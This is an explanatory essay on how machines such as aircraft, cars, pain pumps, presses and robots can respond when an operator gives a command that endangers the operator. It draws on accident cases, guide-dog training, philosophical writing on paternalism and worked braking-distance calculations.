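# How an AI controlling physical systems should respond to an operator's self-endangering command

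## Self-endangering commands and the ways a machine can respond

Aircraft, cars, medical pumps and factory machines normally do what the person at the controls asks. Many also have devices that warn about, weaken or block a command that would hurt that person. Each industry has built its own, such as stall protection in aircraft, driver assistance in cars, dose lockouts in pumps and interlocked guards on presses. More recently, roboticists have started working on the same problem for machines that accept spoken orders.

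On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a twin-engine turboprop, slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A device called the stick shaker shook the control column to warn of an approaching stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled it up and kept pulling while a second device, the stick pusher, pushed the column forward three times. According to *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the plane crashed 27 seconds after the stick shaker first activated.

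People also give self-endangering commands in more ordinary situations. A driver on an icy bend feels the car slide and presses the accelerator, so the wheels spin and the tyres lose the grip they need to steer. A patient after surgery presses the button on a pain pump again before the last dose has taken full effect. A factory worker opens the guard of a press to clear a jam, then pushes the start button with the guard still open.

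All four people are operators, meaning people whose commands the machine normally carries out, whether pilot, driver, passenger, patient or plant worker. A self-endangering command is an input (a movement of a stick or pedal, a button press, a setting, a spoken request) that would put the person giving it at serious risk if the machine carried it out. The definition applies whatever the person's reason for giving the command. It excludes commands that endanger only someone else. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, called auxiliary activation, in which someone without authority presses the button on a patient's pain pump. The drug is just as dangerous to the patient, but the person pressing the button is not in danger.

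### Six situations behind the same input

A pain pump records when a patient presses the button, but not why. Clinicians can divide the number of presses by the number of doses delivered, and the ideal ratio is 1. According to *A practical guide to acute pain management in children*, a ratio above 2 may mean that the pain is badly controlled, the patient is misusing the button, or the pump's settings are too low. These explanations call for different responses, such as giving more of the drug or talking to the patient. Control sticks, pedals and start buttons don't record the operator's reasons either, and at least six situations can produce a command that looks self-endangering.

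The simplest self-endangering command is a slip, an action that departs from what the person meant to do. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, gives pressing the wrong button as an example and warns that training cannot eliminate slips, because they happen in familiar tasks that need little concentration. Drivers make one when they hit the accelerator instead of the brake. *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*, from UN News, reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely to do so than other generations. It also describes a new international rule for cars that detect an obstacle and suppress the acceleration. The rule has been in force since 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations treaty record, but no vehicle had certification under it in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026).

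A person acting on a mistaken belief does what they intended but misunderstands the situation. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres and sees the flow stop at 3,400. The driver may conclude that the overfill probe is faulty and override it without checking. If the probe was working correctly, the override spills fuel around the driver.

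Fatigue, alcohol, lack of oxygen and illness can impair the judgement behind a command. With a pain pump, the requested drug can impair it too. Califano and colleagues consider the pump unsuitable for patients with delirium or dementia because its safety depends on an alert person who understands the button, and they list sedative drugs among the things that take away that alertness.

An operator may also take an informed risk. The press worker may know what the open guard means but want the line running again. HSE calls deliberate departures from a procedure "violations" and describes them as usually well-meaning attempts to get the job done. It adds that people often mistake the errors of badly trained workers for violations, so a designer who treats every start with an open guard as a conscious shortcut will misread some of them. Some operators intend to injure themselves. Their movement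 of the controls may look the same as a slip, though they need entirely different help.

Finally, the command may be dangerous and still be the best one available. A driver who accelerates hard through smoke with a fire close behind accepts one serious risk to escape a worse one. The machine's sensors may miss the fire that justifies the command. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot taxi whose passenger needs a hospital and orders an illegal U-turn; the taxi refuses and the passenger forces it to turn. To judge danger, then, the machine has to compare the risk of carrying out the command with the risk of the best alternative at that moment. Checking speed against a fixed limit does not do this. Blocking the driver's escape would be a false intervention, in which the machine stops or overrides a command that was safe or the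 best available. The opposite failure, a missed intervention, is carrying out a command that the machine should have stopped.

The cause of a real self-endangering command can be hard to identify. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, named the Colgan captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker as the probable cause of the crash. The FAA account links that response to startle and confusion, a history of failed tests, and possible fatigue, though nobody could establish what part fatigue played. Training at the time did not help, because it taught pilots to recover from an approaching stall by adding full power and holding altitude, and did not tell them to lower the nose first. Investigators had the flight recorders and months to study them, but could not fully separate reflex, mistaken belief and fatigue as causes of the captain's pull on the controls. A machine has to respond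 within seconds, so its design cannot depend on confidently diagnosing why the operator gave the command.

Whether the command is a mistake or an informed choice still matters when the machine can tell. If a driver hits the accelerator by mistake, blocking it does what the driver wanted. Overruling an operator who understands the risk and wants to take it raises the ethical question of paternalism.

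### The responses, from least to most intrusive

| Response | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Carries out the command as given | A pump delivers the dose |
| Warn | Leaves the command alone and alerts the operator | A stick shaker rattles the column |
| Add friction | Puts a delay, extra effort or a confirmation in the way, which the operator can get past | A pump asks for a second confirmation of an unusual setting |
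| Limit | Carries out part of the command | A car delivers less power than the pedal demands |
| Refuse | Carries out none of it | A press stays still while its guard is open |
| Take over | Replaces the command with a manoeuvre of its own | A stick pusher lowers the nose |

Limits can be hard or soft. The operator cannot exceed a hard limit by any normal input. A soft limit resists the input or warns the operator, who can still deliberately exceed it. Designers usually set either kind near the edge of the envelope, the range of speeds, angles, doses or pressures within which the machine is known to be safe.

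How far a response intrudes and how firmly it holds are separate properties, and the designers of any machine need to decide on each. The stick pusher on the Colgan aircraft took over the controls, the most intrusive response in the table, yet the captain overrode it. When it fired for the second time, he pulled with 90 pounds of force and temporarily disconnected it. A modest hard limit on pitch would have intruded less on most flights and held more firmly on this one. Manufacturers and pilots have long disputed whether aircraft should have such limits.

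Working devices often combine responses. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires large lifting machines both to warn the driver of an overload and to prevent the dangerous movement. A pain pump has a lockout interval after each dose, during which pressing the button delivers nothing. These refusals also limit the total dose over an hour.

A warning also carries risk, even though it sits near the top of the table. The Colgan shaker went off at 131 knots, when the aircraft was still 20 knots above its actual stall speed, partly because the crew had left a switch in its icing position and chosen an approach speed that did not match. The aircraft was flying normally when the warning came. The pilot then pulled back on the controls, and the aircraft stalled.

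Notification means telling a third party, such as a controller, an emergency service, a clinician or a relative, about the command or the operator's state. It can accompany any of the responses, so it has no fixed place in the order. A pump can deliver every permitted dose and still alert a nurse to frequent button presses, and a machine can refuse a command without notifying anyone. Some operators would mind a silent report to their employer more than an open refusal, so complying and notifying is not always gentler than refusing.

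### The guide dog, and the difference between refusing and taking over

Guide dogs are the familiar example of useful disobedience. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, explains that the blind handler listens to the flow of traffic and gives the command "forward". The dog watches for cars that turn across the crossing or run the light, and stays where it is until the way is safe. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* says the dog should refuse however strongly the handler urges it on. The refusal lasts only until the danger passes. In a training exercise from Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), the handler praises the dog for disobeying, waits for the car to pull away, reassesses the crossing and gives the same command again.

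Trainers also teach the dog to leave some decisions to the handler. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture*, when something blocks the whole pavement, the dog should lead the handler close enough to touch the obstacle and should not turn off the route without a command. The handler then learns why they have stopped and chooses the way round.

In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) proposed that robot assistants should be able to refuse a dangerous command, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. Most later work on robot disobedience borrows this example. It is a good model for cases where the operator is unaware of the danger. The dog can see the car and the handler cannot, so the refusal corrects a mistaken belief, and nearly every handler would endorse it on learning about the car. The example is much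 less useful for deciding how to respond to an operator who has seen the danger and accepts it.

Guide dogs can take over as well as refuse. On the six-level scale of machine autonomy in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), a dog that refuses to step into the road acts at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle acts at level 3, because it briefly controls where both of them go. To justify refusing a command, a machine must be right that obeying would be worse than leaving things as they are. To justify taking over, it must also be right that its own manoeuvre is better than anything the operator was about to do, and it must be able to carry that manoeuvre out. While a takeover lasts, the operator is not free to try something else, as they would be after a refusal, and any injury that follows comes from a movement the machine chose.

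It would be convenient if refusal were therefore always the cautious choice. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, show what that assumption looks like when someone writes it down. In their model a leader proposes an action *a* in a state *s*, and a follower, who can recognise harmful actions that the leader cannot, either obeys or disobeys. Obeying moves the pair to a new state. Disobeying leaves everything where it was:

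*T*(*s*, *a*, obey) = *s*′  and  *T*(*s*, *a*, disobey) = *s*

The leader scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. The best follower therefore blocks harmful actions and obeys the rest, and the pair eventually reaches the goal if a safe route exists. If none exists, they are in what the paper calls a safety trap, where the follower can keep scoring for preventing harm while the leader never reaches the goal. A worker whose jammed press won't start and doesn't show how to clear the jam is in a similar position, and has a reason to bypass the guard.

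The second equation is the weak point. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real guide dog's surroundings change. For a moving machine, the equation should read *T*(*s*, *a*, disobey) = *d*(*s*), where *d*(*s*) is whatever happens next if nobody acts. Refusal is safe when *d*(*s*) is safe, as it is for a press that stays still with its guard open. The Colgan aircraft had just lost 50 knots in 21 seconds, and ignoring the captain's pull would not by itself have restored any speed. A car that suppresses acceleration when it detects a barrier ahead protects its driver in a car park but may kill the driver on a railway crossing. Guide Dogs for the Blind tells handlers that near a moving car the dog may stop or back up, but may also keep its pace or speed up, because standing still halfway across a road can be the worst choice.

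### Risk to the operator and risk to other people

Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects people nearby. They reason that an operator can accept a risk for themselves, but the worker at the next machine has not accepted it. They depart from this rule when they discuss a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its owner in front of a car, saying the owner should have no choice. The most likely way to reconcile the two positions is that the owner cannot see the car and so has not accepted the risk of being hit. If so, the right to override depends on what the operator knows as well as on who would be hurt.

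Some commands endanger only the operator, mostly on the ground and indoors. The patient with the pain pump and a lone worker at a press come close to this. Commands to vehicles and aircraft nearly always endanger other people too. The Colgan captain's command killed him, the 48 other people on board and one person in the house the aircraft struck. A driver who accelerates on ice may have passengers and will usually face oncoming traffic.

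A car maker can justify many interventions by the danger to others, without having to settle whether a driver alone on an empty road may take the same risk. But responses that protect the driver can also endanger others. An emergency swerve that saves the driver can put the car into a cyclist, and the driver fleeing a fire may be right about their own safety but wrong about the safety of people walking along the same road. The system therefore needs to check separately how a response chosen for the operator's sake would affect everyone else.

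### The questions a designer must answer

The questions come in an order, because each answer narrows the ones after it.

1. Is the command dangerous, compared with the alternatives open at that moment? If it is not, the machine should comply.
2. Why did the operator give it? The six situations are the candidates, and several may fit.
3. How sure can the machine be of those two answers? A clear view of an open guard supports a firmer response than a guess about a driver's state of mind.
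4. How much time is left before the harm becomes unavoidable? A confirmation prompt is useless if the crash will come before the operator can read it.
5. What is the least intrusive response that will work? It has to work on this operator in the time available, and refusal counts only if doing nothing is safe.
6. Who else must know? The answer may be nobody, or it may be a nurse, an air traffic controller or the people in the machine's path.

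Mirsky puts similar steps in a different order for robots. The machine interprets the instruction and infers the person's plan before checking that plan for danger. This order suits an assistant with time to talk, such as a guide robot that foresees a dangerous crossing several streets ahead and suggests another route. Checking for danger first suits machines that receive thousands of harmless inputs an hour and don't need to ask the reasons for most of them. These machines sometimes have to reassess the danger once they learn the reason for a command, for example that the driver is fleeing a fire.

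A machine may also have too little time to ask why the operator gave a command. A stick pusher responds to the state of the aircraft, whatever the pilot's reasons. The Colgan aircraft was about 1,500 feet above the ground on its final approach, and it is hard to think of a reason to hold a stall at that height that would have made it wrong for the pusher to act.

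## When a machine may protect a person from their own command

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Its rule, now known as the harm principle, is that society may use power over a person against his will only to keep him from harming other people. Benefit to the person himself, whether to his body or his character, "is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may argue with him, persuade him or plead with him for his own sake, but they may not compel him, because "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". A machine built on this principle could warn an operator who was endangering only themselves, but would then have to comply. Mill restricts the principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", so it does not cover children.

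Near the end of *On Liberty*, Mill also describes a case in which force is acceptable, and later writers keep returning to it. A person is about to cross a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe", and there is no time to warn him. Anyone who sees this may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", since liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

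A machine seldom has the certainty Mill requires. A car can detect ice on a bend, but ice only makes a crash more likely, so on a strict reading Mill would allow the car only to warn the driver. But his exception for people in a state of excitement is broad. It covers a pilot startled by a stick shaker and a driver who panics with a foot on the wrong pedal, neither of whom has time to take in an explanation.

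### Soft and hard paternalism

*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for calling an act paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. A stall protection system that saves the pilot and 48 other people on board doesn't meet the third condition, so it doesn't need a paternalistic defence.

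Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is not informed, voluntary or competent. Hard paternalism sometimes allows it even when the choice is all three. Dworkin illustrates the difference with Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Suppose the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to, while a hard paternalist might still stop him.

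In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Joel Feinberg worked out what the soft version would require in practice. He imagines a Mr Roe who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is safe, Feinberg approves of refusing him, because this protects him from his own ignorance. If Roe says he wants the harm, the request is so odd that the state may presume something has clouded his judgement and stop him until evidence shows the choice is really his. If Roe knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would not forbid the drug, though he might let the state make it harder to get and constantly remind users of the danger. He makes an exception for a drug that gives an hour's mild euphoria and then a painful death, because wanting that would again cast doubt on Roe's judgement.

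Roe makes the same request each time, just as operators with different reasons may press the same pedal. A machine with two seconds to act can't ask why, as the doctor can. Feinberg argues that calm, informed people so rarely choose certain actions that it is reasonable to presume the person doesn't mean the choice, stop the action first and ask afterwards. But he insists that evidence must be able to overturn this presumption, so a machine that relies on it needs some way for the operator to show that they mean the command.

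Feinberg also treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's later work requires a choice to be "voluntary enough", with a higher standard the larger and harder to reverse the possible harm. A pain pump built this way might require one confirmation for a slightly unusual setting, but much stronger evidence that the choice is voluntary before accepting a setting that could stop the patient's breathing.

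A serious risk can still be worth taking. Feinberg lists what a person should consider: how likely the harm is, how serious it is, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. A car's sensors can help estimate how likely and how serious a crash would be, and can sometimes help find a safer alternative, but they reveal almost nothing about the goal. Feinberg calls it unreasonable to drive at 60 miles an hour through a 20 zone to reach a party on time, but thinks 50 may be reasonable when taking a pregnant wife to the maternity ward. A system that measured only speed would treat the two drivers much alike. Both drivers also endanger pedestrians, which Feinberg leaves aside here.

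### The case for overriding an informed operator

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism on the evidence that people make predictable mistakes. She begins with a man about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. If he refused to believe a warning, she would pull his arm away from his mouth. A soft paternalist can agree, since the man is mistaken about what he is drinking. Conly then argues that many people who have the facts are in a similar position. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets have heard about the risk, but they may not grasp how likely an injury is or imagine what life would be like after one. She finds no clear point at which a person becomes informed, so she abandons the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. She judges an interference by whether it does more good than harm, counting the resentment it causes as a harm.

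Seat belt laws are her most familiar example. People widely accept them even for sober, competent adults, because the injuries are severe and immediate, and nothing else would prevent them. In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin admits that he neglects to fasten his own belt, even though he weighs the risk against the inconvenience roughly as everyone else does. Forcing him to wear it would serve a preference he already has. He finds it harder to justify forcing someone who has considered the risk and cares more about the inconvenience, although he is inclined to call that weighing irrational.

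Conly's opponents can dispute the psychological research or the conclusion she draws from it. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) disputes the research on systematic error and discusses Conly among the writers who rely on it. Even if the research is sound, an argument about who is rational may, as Dworkin warns, be a disguised argument about values. Arneson, who favours some hard paternalism, describes a man who impulsively races his car on a foggy, windy road. The man may be acting entirely in character, and may stand by the decision even if it ends badly. Calling him irrational for valuing excitement over safety would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

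For machines, much of Conly's best evidence also supports only soft paternalism, which already covers predictable errors such as mistaking the accelerator for the brake. Her argument for hard paternalism is needed for errors that calm people make with the facts in front of them, such as following other cars too closely after twenty years of doing so without a crash. Designers would need evidence that the driver is misjudging the risk, and disagreeing with the driver's priorities would not be enough.

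Another argument for hard protection is that some choices end a person's ability to choose. Even Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that paternalism may be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts. A machine that refuses a dangerous command usually takes away one choice to prevent a fatal crash or severe brain injury, which would take away every later one.

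Taken alone, the principle would ban mountaineering. Dworkin replies that people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, even very great ones, and he considers how much a restriction interferes with a person's life. A seat belt barely affects a drive, but a ban on climbing ends an activity that may be central to someone's idea of who they are. Machine limits that seem similar can differ in the same way. A limit on bank angle barely affects an airline pilot on a normal flight, but in an aerobatic aircraft it would prevent the manoeuvres that the pilot bought the aircraft to fly.

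### The case against it

One objection to overriding operators is that they often know things the machine doesn't. Dworkin quotes Mill's claim that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and Mill's warning that when the public interferes with private conduct, the odds are that it does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". But knowing one's own circumstances doesn't mean knowing everything about the machine. The Colgan captain did not know his angle to the air better than the sensors did. The objection is strongest when the danger depends on the operator's purpose or surroundings, as it does for the driver escaping a fire, and weak when the danger depends on a quantity that the machine measures well and the operator can't feel.

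Another objection is that the risk belongs to the operator, however good the machine's information is. Feinberg opposes hard paternalism on this ground, writing that a life threatened by a person's own rashness "belongs to him and to no one else". Malm (2005) quotes him calling sovereignty "an all or nothing concept", so on his view it makes no difference how small the coercion is or how great the harm it prevents. Arneson answers that interferences with a right vary in size. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both limit self-determination, but he thinks it "fanaticism" to treat them alike when a slight restriction would prevent an enormous loss. Arneson seems right that an absolute rule is implausible, but his argument supports small restrictions with large benefits, and taking the controls away from an operator is not a small restriction.

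The third worry is how protection affects people over time. Feinberg writes that adults treated as children "will come in time to be like children", because they lose the power to judge for themselves. Conly disagrees. Following Aristotle, she argues that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. Neither offers measurements from pilots or drivers, and the answer probably depends on the design. An operator can learn from a refusal that comes with a reason, as a blind handler does when the guide dog leads them up to the obstacle. A driver can't learn from a silent correction, and may go on believing that their own steering was fine. Silent corrections also make responsibility unclear, because a driver who can't tell which movements were their own can hardly answer for them.

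Some people will also mind what a protection implies about them. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than one individual's judgement about another, because the laws discriminate less between people. A car that refuses to accelerate because it classifies its driver as confused implies something about that driver, which a speed limit built into every car of the model does not. But the general limit also blocks drivers who know what they are doing. A designer can make the system distinguish between drivers more accurately only by having it judge each of them more closely.

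### Consent given in advance

Under Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it, so an operator who agreed to an intervention beforehand has much less reason to object. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast before they sail past the Sirens and tells them to refuse any later order to release him. When he gives that order, they may ignore it, because it is the change of mind he wanted to guard against.

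A machine can offer the same arrangement. Someone who works alone with a bench saw and knows they take chances when tired could set it in the morning not to start after nine at night. If they press the button at ten, the refusal carries out their own earlier decision. The case for a factory setting is weaker, because nobody asked the buyer. Dworkin argues that rational people, aware of their own weaknesses, would accept certain protections as "social insurance policies", but he calls this a more or less blank cheque and wants careful limits on it. When an employer or a parent switches on a protection, that does not amount to the operator's consent either, though they may have other good reasons to do it.

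Now suppose that the saw's owner slept all afternoon and needs to cut a board to cover a window that a storm has just broken. They are wide awake and have a reason they didn't foresee in the morning. Odysseus's crew had grounds to ignore him because the song had changed his mind. Those grounds don't apply here, but the saw can't detect the difference because it registers only a button press at ten o'clock.

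Psychiatrists face a harder version of this problem with Ulysses contracts, in which patients authorise compulsory treatment for a future crisis. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* grants that "self-paternalism" sounds more attractive than paternalism from outside, but objects that the caregiver may have to overrule a patient who has changed her mind and is still competent to decide. Dworkin quotes a related objection from Mill's writing on government. Mill presumes that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but he thinks this presumption weakens when someone tries to decide irrevocably, before having any experience of the matter, what will be best for them much later.

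Patients with heart implants sometimes change their minds for good reasons. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (2025) describes a hospice patient who wanted his ICD switched off so that it would not prolong his dying, and the ethics consultants supported him. In *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, Pullman and Hodgkinson describe a more difficult request, from a competent patient who wanted his ICD removed even though it had saved his life at least twice. His doctors warned that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. The consultation lasted more than eight months.

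A saw's designer has to plan for the owner's change of mind in advance, because the saw can't discuss it with them. The setting should record what it guards against, in this case tiredness, and should expire unless the owner renews it. The owner also needs a way to cancel it that is hard to use on impulse when tired, such as a twenty-minute delay or a code that a friend holds. With the delay, the owner with the broken window would have to wait twenty minutes. Where a delay of that length could be dangerous, as in a moving vehicle, the machine should enforce the operator's earlier consent only if it can detect the condition the operator named.

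### What philosophers and engineers have written about machines

Jason Millar, in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), uses the ICD to argue that technology is not morally neutral. A proxy is someone who makes decisions on a patient's behalf. When an ICD shocks a dying patient, it carries out a decision about that patient's treatment, and if nobody discussed it with them, the designer's settings have taken the proxy's place. Millar concludes that an ICD must have a switch to deactivate it, and that users should explicitly choose settings with this kind of moral weight. He accepts that devices must guard against accidents, but he treats guarding against a competent person's deliberate act as a separate question, which he wants engineers not to settle unintentionally. His argument suits a device whose shocks affect one person's body, but it applies poorly to a car, because the driver's chosen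 settings also affect everyone nearby.

The philosopher Jilles Smids reaches a much stricter conclusion about cars. Intelligent speed adaptation either warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or restricts the engine so that they can't. Smids argues for making warning and limiting versions compulsory in all cars, because speeding imposes unacceptable risks on other road users. He answers the objection that the system may add some risk for drivers by saying that they should accept it to reduce the risk to others. His argument justifies limits by the need to prevent harm to other people, as Mill's harm principle allows, so it doesn't support limiting a driver who is alone on a private track.

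Slavkovik and colleagues cover machines in general. Their table sets out which refusals a user should be able to overrule:

| Reason for the refusal | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including people nearby | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
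| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

To overrule a refusal based on safety or efficiency, the user must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the consequences. Ethical, social and legal objections call for a dialogue between user and machine, which suits a household robot better than an aircraft close to the ground. One command can raise several kinds of objection. If a driver wants to speed past a school, they may overrule the objection that it is illegal but not the objection that it endangers others. The stricter rule has to apply, because otherwise a driver could get around the protection of other people by arguing about the law.

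The row on the user's own safety follows Feinberg, but the paper supports it weakly. Its example is a medical robot that refuses a risky technique a surgeon considers necessary, but the patient bears that risk, not the surgeon who gives the command. Accepting liability is also poor evidence of a voluntary choice, since a drunk or panicking operator can still press "accept".

That row is also hard to reconcile with the paper's robot guide dog, whose owner gets no choice. The owner's ignorance of the car can justify the first refusal, but if the robot warns that a car is running the red light and the owner repeats the command, the table's rule requires the robot to go. The paper's stated reason for denying the owner a choice, that obeying would cause direct and serious harm, still applies after the warning. If that reason is decisive, the paper's position is hard paternalism for grave and immediate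 harm, and the table needs another row. Feinberg would allow a middle course in which the robot waits, because the command is so strange, and checks that the owner has understood, by which time the car will have passed.

### A rule for each situation

These rules apply when the operator alone is at risk. If the command also endangers other people, the harm principle may justify a firmer response. "Broad agreement" means soft and hard paternalists can both accept the rule. Arneson points out that some philosophers reject even soft paternalism and would let competent adults act on poor judgement as long as nobody coerces them.

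| Situation | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Block or correct the input, and let the operator give the intended command | Broad agreement |
| Mistaken belief | Stop the command if there is no time to explain; otherwise explain, then let the operator decide | Broad agreement |
| Impaired judgement | Hold back dangerous commands while the impairment lasts, and carry out safe ones as usual | Broad agreement, with dispute about how much impairment is enough |
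| Informed risk | Warn, add friction in proportion to the harm, then comply | Broad agreement on the warning; a final refusal depends on hard paternalism |
| Intended self-injury | Stop the command and get a person to assess the operator | Broad agreement on a temporary stop; a permanent one, after a finding that the choice is voluntary, depends on hard paternalism |
| Dangerous but the best option available | Comply | Broad agreement, since blocking the command leaves the operator worse off |

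The rule for impaired judgement does not restrict safe commands because, as Feinberg says, there is no reason to stop a drunk from walking home along a safe road. A car that detects alcohol and refuses to drive should still unlock its doors and run the heater.

An interlock that stops a press worker from starting the machine with its guard open can often be defended without hard paternalism, even though the worker seems to be the clearest case of someone taking an informed risk. Mill accepts in principle that society may require employers to protect people in dangerous jobs. Fear of losing a bonus or a job also makes the worker's choice less voluntary. And workers may want the guard as a group even though each would gain by opening it. In Dworkin's example of limits on working hours, each employee has a reason to work longer than the others, so only a rule that binds everyone gives them what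 they all prefer. These arguments don't apply to a hobbyist who owns the press and works alone.

A designer who wants the machine to refuse the hobbyist outright has to rely on hard paternalism, and Dworkin's essay sets conditions for that. Whoever imposes the restriction must show what the harm is and how probable it is, and must use the least restrictive measure that achieves the purpose, even if it costs more or is less convenient. For the press, that could mean a control that requires both hands to be well away from the moving parts, which would protect the hobbyist's fingers and still let them run the machine with the guard open.

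## Predicting whether a command will cause harm

A press needs only a switch on its guard to detect that starting would be dangerous. A moving vehicle has to predict the danger, because the harm is usually still seconds away when the operator gives the command. The prediction has four steps:

1. Measure the current state, such as speed, direction and the distance to whatever lies ahead.
2. Simulate the command forward, using a model of the vehicle to find the path it would follow if it obeyed.
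3. Compare that path with the hazard, which may be an obstacle or the edge of the envelope.
4. Find the last moment at which an escape, such as braking or steering away, would still work.

The machine repeats these steps many times a second, so it can keep obeying as long as an escape will still exist at its next check. Most drivers heading fast for a stopped lorry 200 metres away are about to brake, though they may look reckless. Waiting until the last safe moment gives the driver the most time to respond, which reduces false interventions.

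### When a car must warn and when it must brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* = 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 m

If the system takes 0.2 seconds to detect the danger and apply the brakes, the car travels another 6 metres before braking, so the system must start responding about 62 metres from the obstacle. If the driver is also accelerating at 3 m/s², that distance rises to about 65 metres.

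A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking, so a warning has to come at least about 101 metres before the obstacle. For the next 1.3 seconds, until the car is 62 metres away, the machine can still stop in time but a driver who has not yet noticed the obstacle cannot. Closer than that, braking only makes the impact slower.

Sensor error and a wet road change both limits. The table assumes that the sensor may overestimate the distance to the obstacle by up to 5 metres and that a wet road reduces braking to 5 m/s².

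| Conditions | Machine must brake by | Driver must get a warning by |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, accurate sensor | 62 m | 101 m |
| Dry road, possible 5 m error | 67 m | 106 m |
| Wet road, accurate sensor | 96 m | 135 m |
| Wet road, possible 5 m error | 101 m | 140 m |

The gap between the two limits stays at 39 metres, because it depends only on the car's speed and on how much faster the machine reacts than the driver.

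Small errors can have large effects. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 metres and the machine makes no allowance for it, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the machine assumes a dry road but the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s (66 km/h).

A machine that allowed for a wet road and a sensor error on every trip would brake at 101 metres. On a dry road, a driver at that distance still has time to respond to a warning, so the machine would override many people who were about to brake anyway. Braking later would reduce these false interventions but increase missed ones, while a better estimate of the road's grip reduces both.

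A driver who is too close to stop may still be able to swerve. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 metres at this speed. If the next lane is clear and the driver means to use it, automatic braking at 62 metres is a false intervention. But the machine can't assume that swerving is safe if it can't detect whether someone is in that lane.

### Qantas Flight 72

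An error of 5 metres is small compared with some that have occurred in aircraft. Instead of running a full simulation, stall protection often compares the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, with a threshold somewhat below the stall angle. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure the angle of attack. If the reading is far above the true angle, the protection can push the nose down when the aircraft is flying normally.

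This happened on 7 October 2008 to Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of its three air data units, which process the sensor readings, began sending bursts of wrong values. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, the unit was probably labelling one measurement's values as another's. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* says it labelled altitude data as angle of attack.

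The flight control computers had a defence against a single bad reading. They normally averaged the angles from the first two units. If one of those differed greatly from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get past this defence. When one did, the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and commanded the nose down.

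The captain pulled his sidestick fully back, but the computers blocked his command for almost two seconds. The dive threw nearly everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured on the flight. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less steeply. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed.

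Airbus rewrote the logic. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) explains that the new version has no 1.2-second memory. It checks whether the three angles agree and whether any of them is fluctuating. If it finds a problem, it ignores the unit at fault for the rest of the flight.

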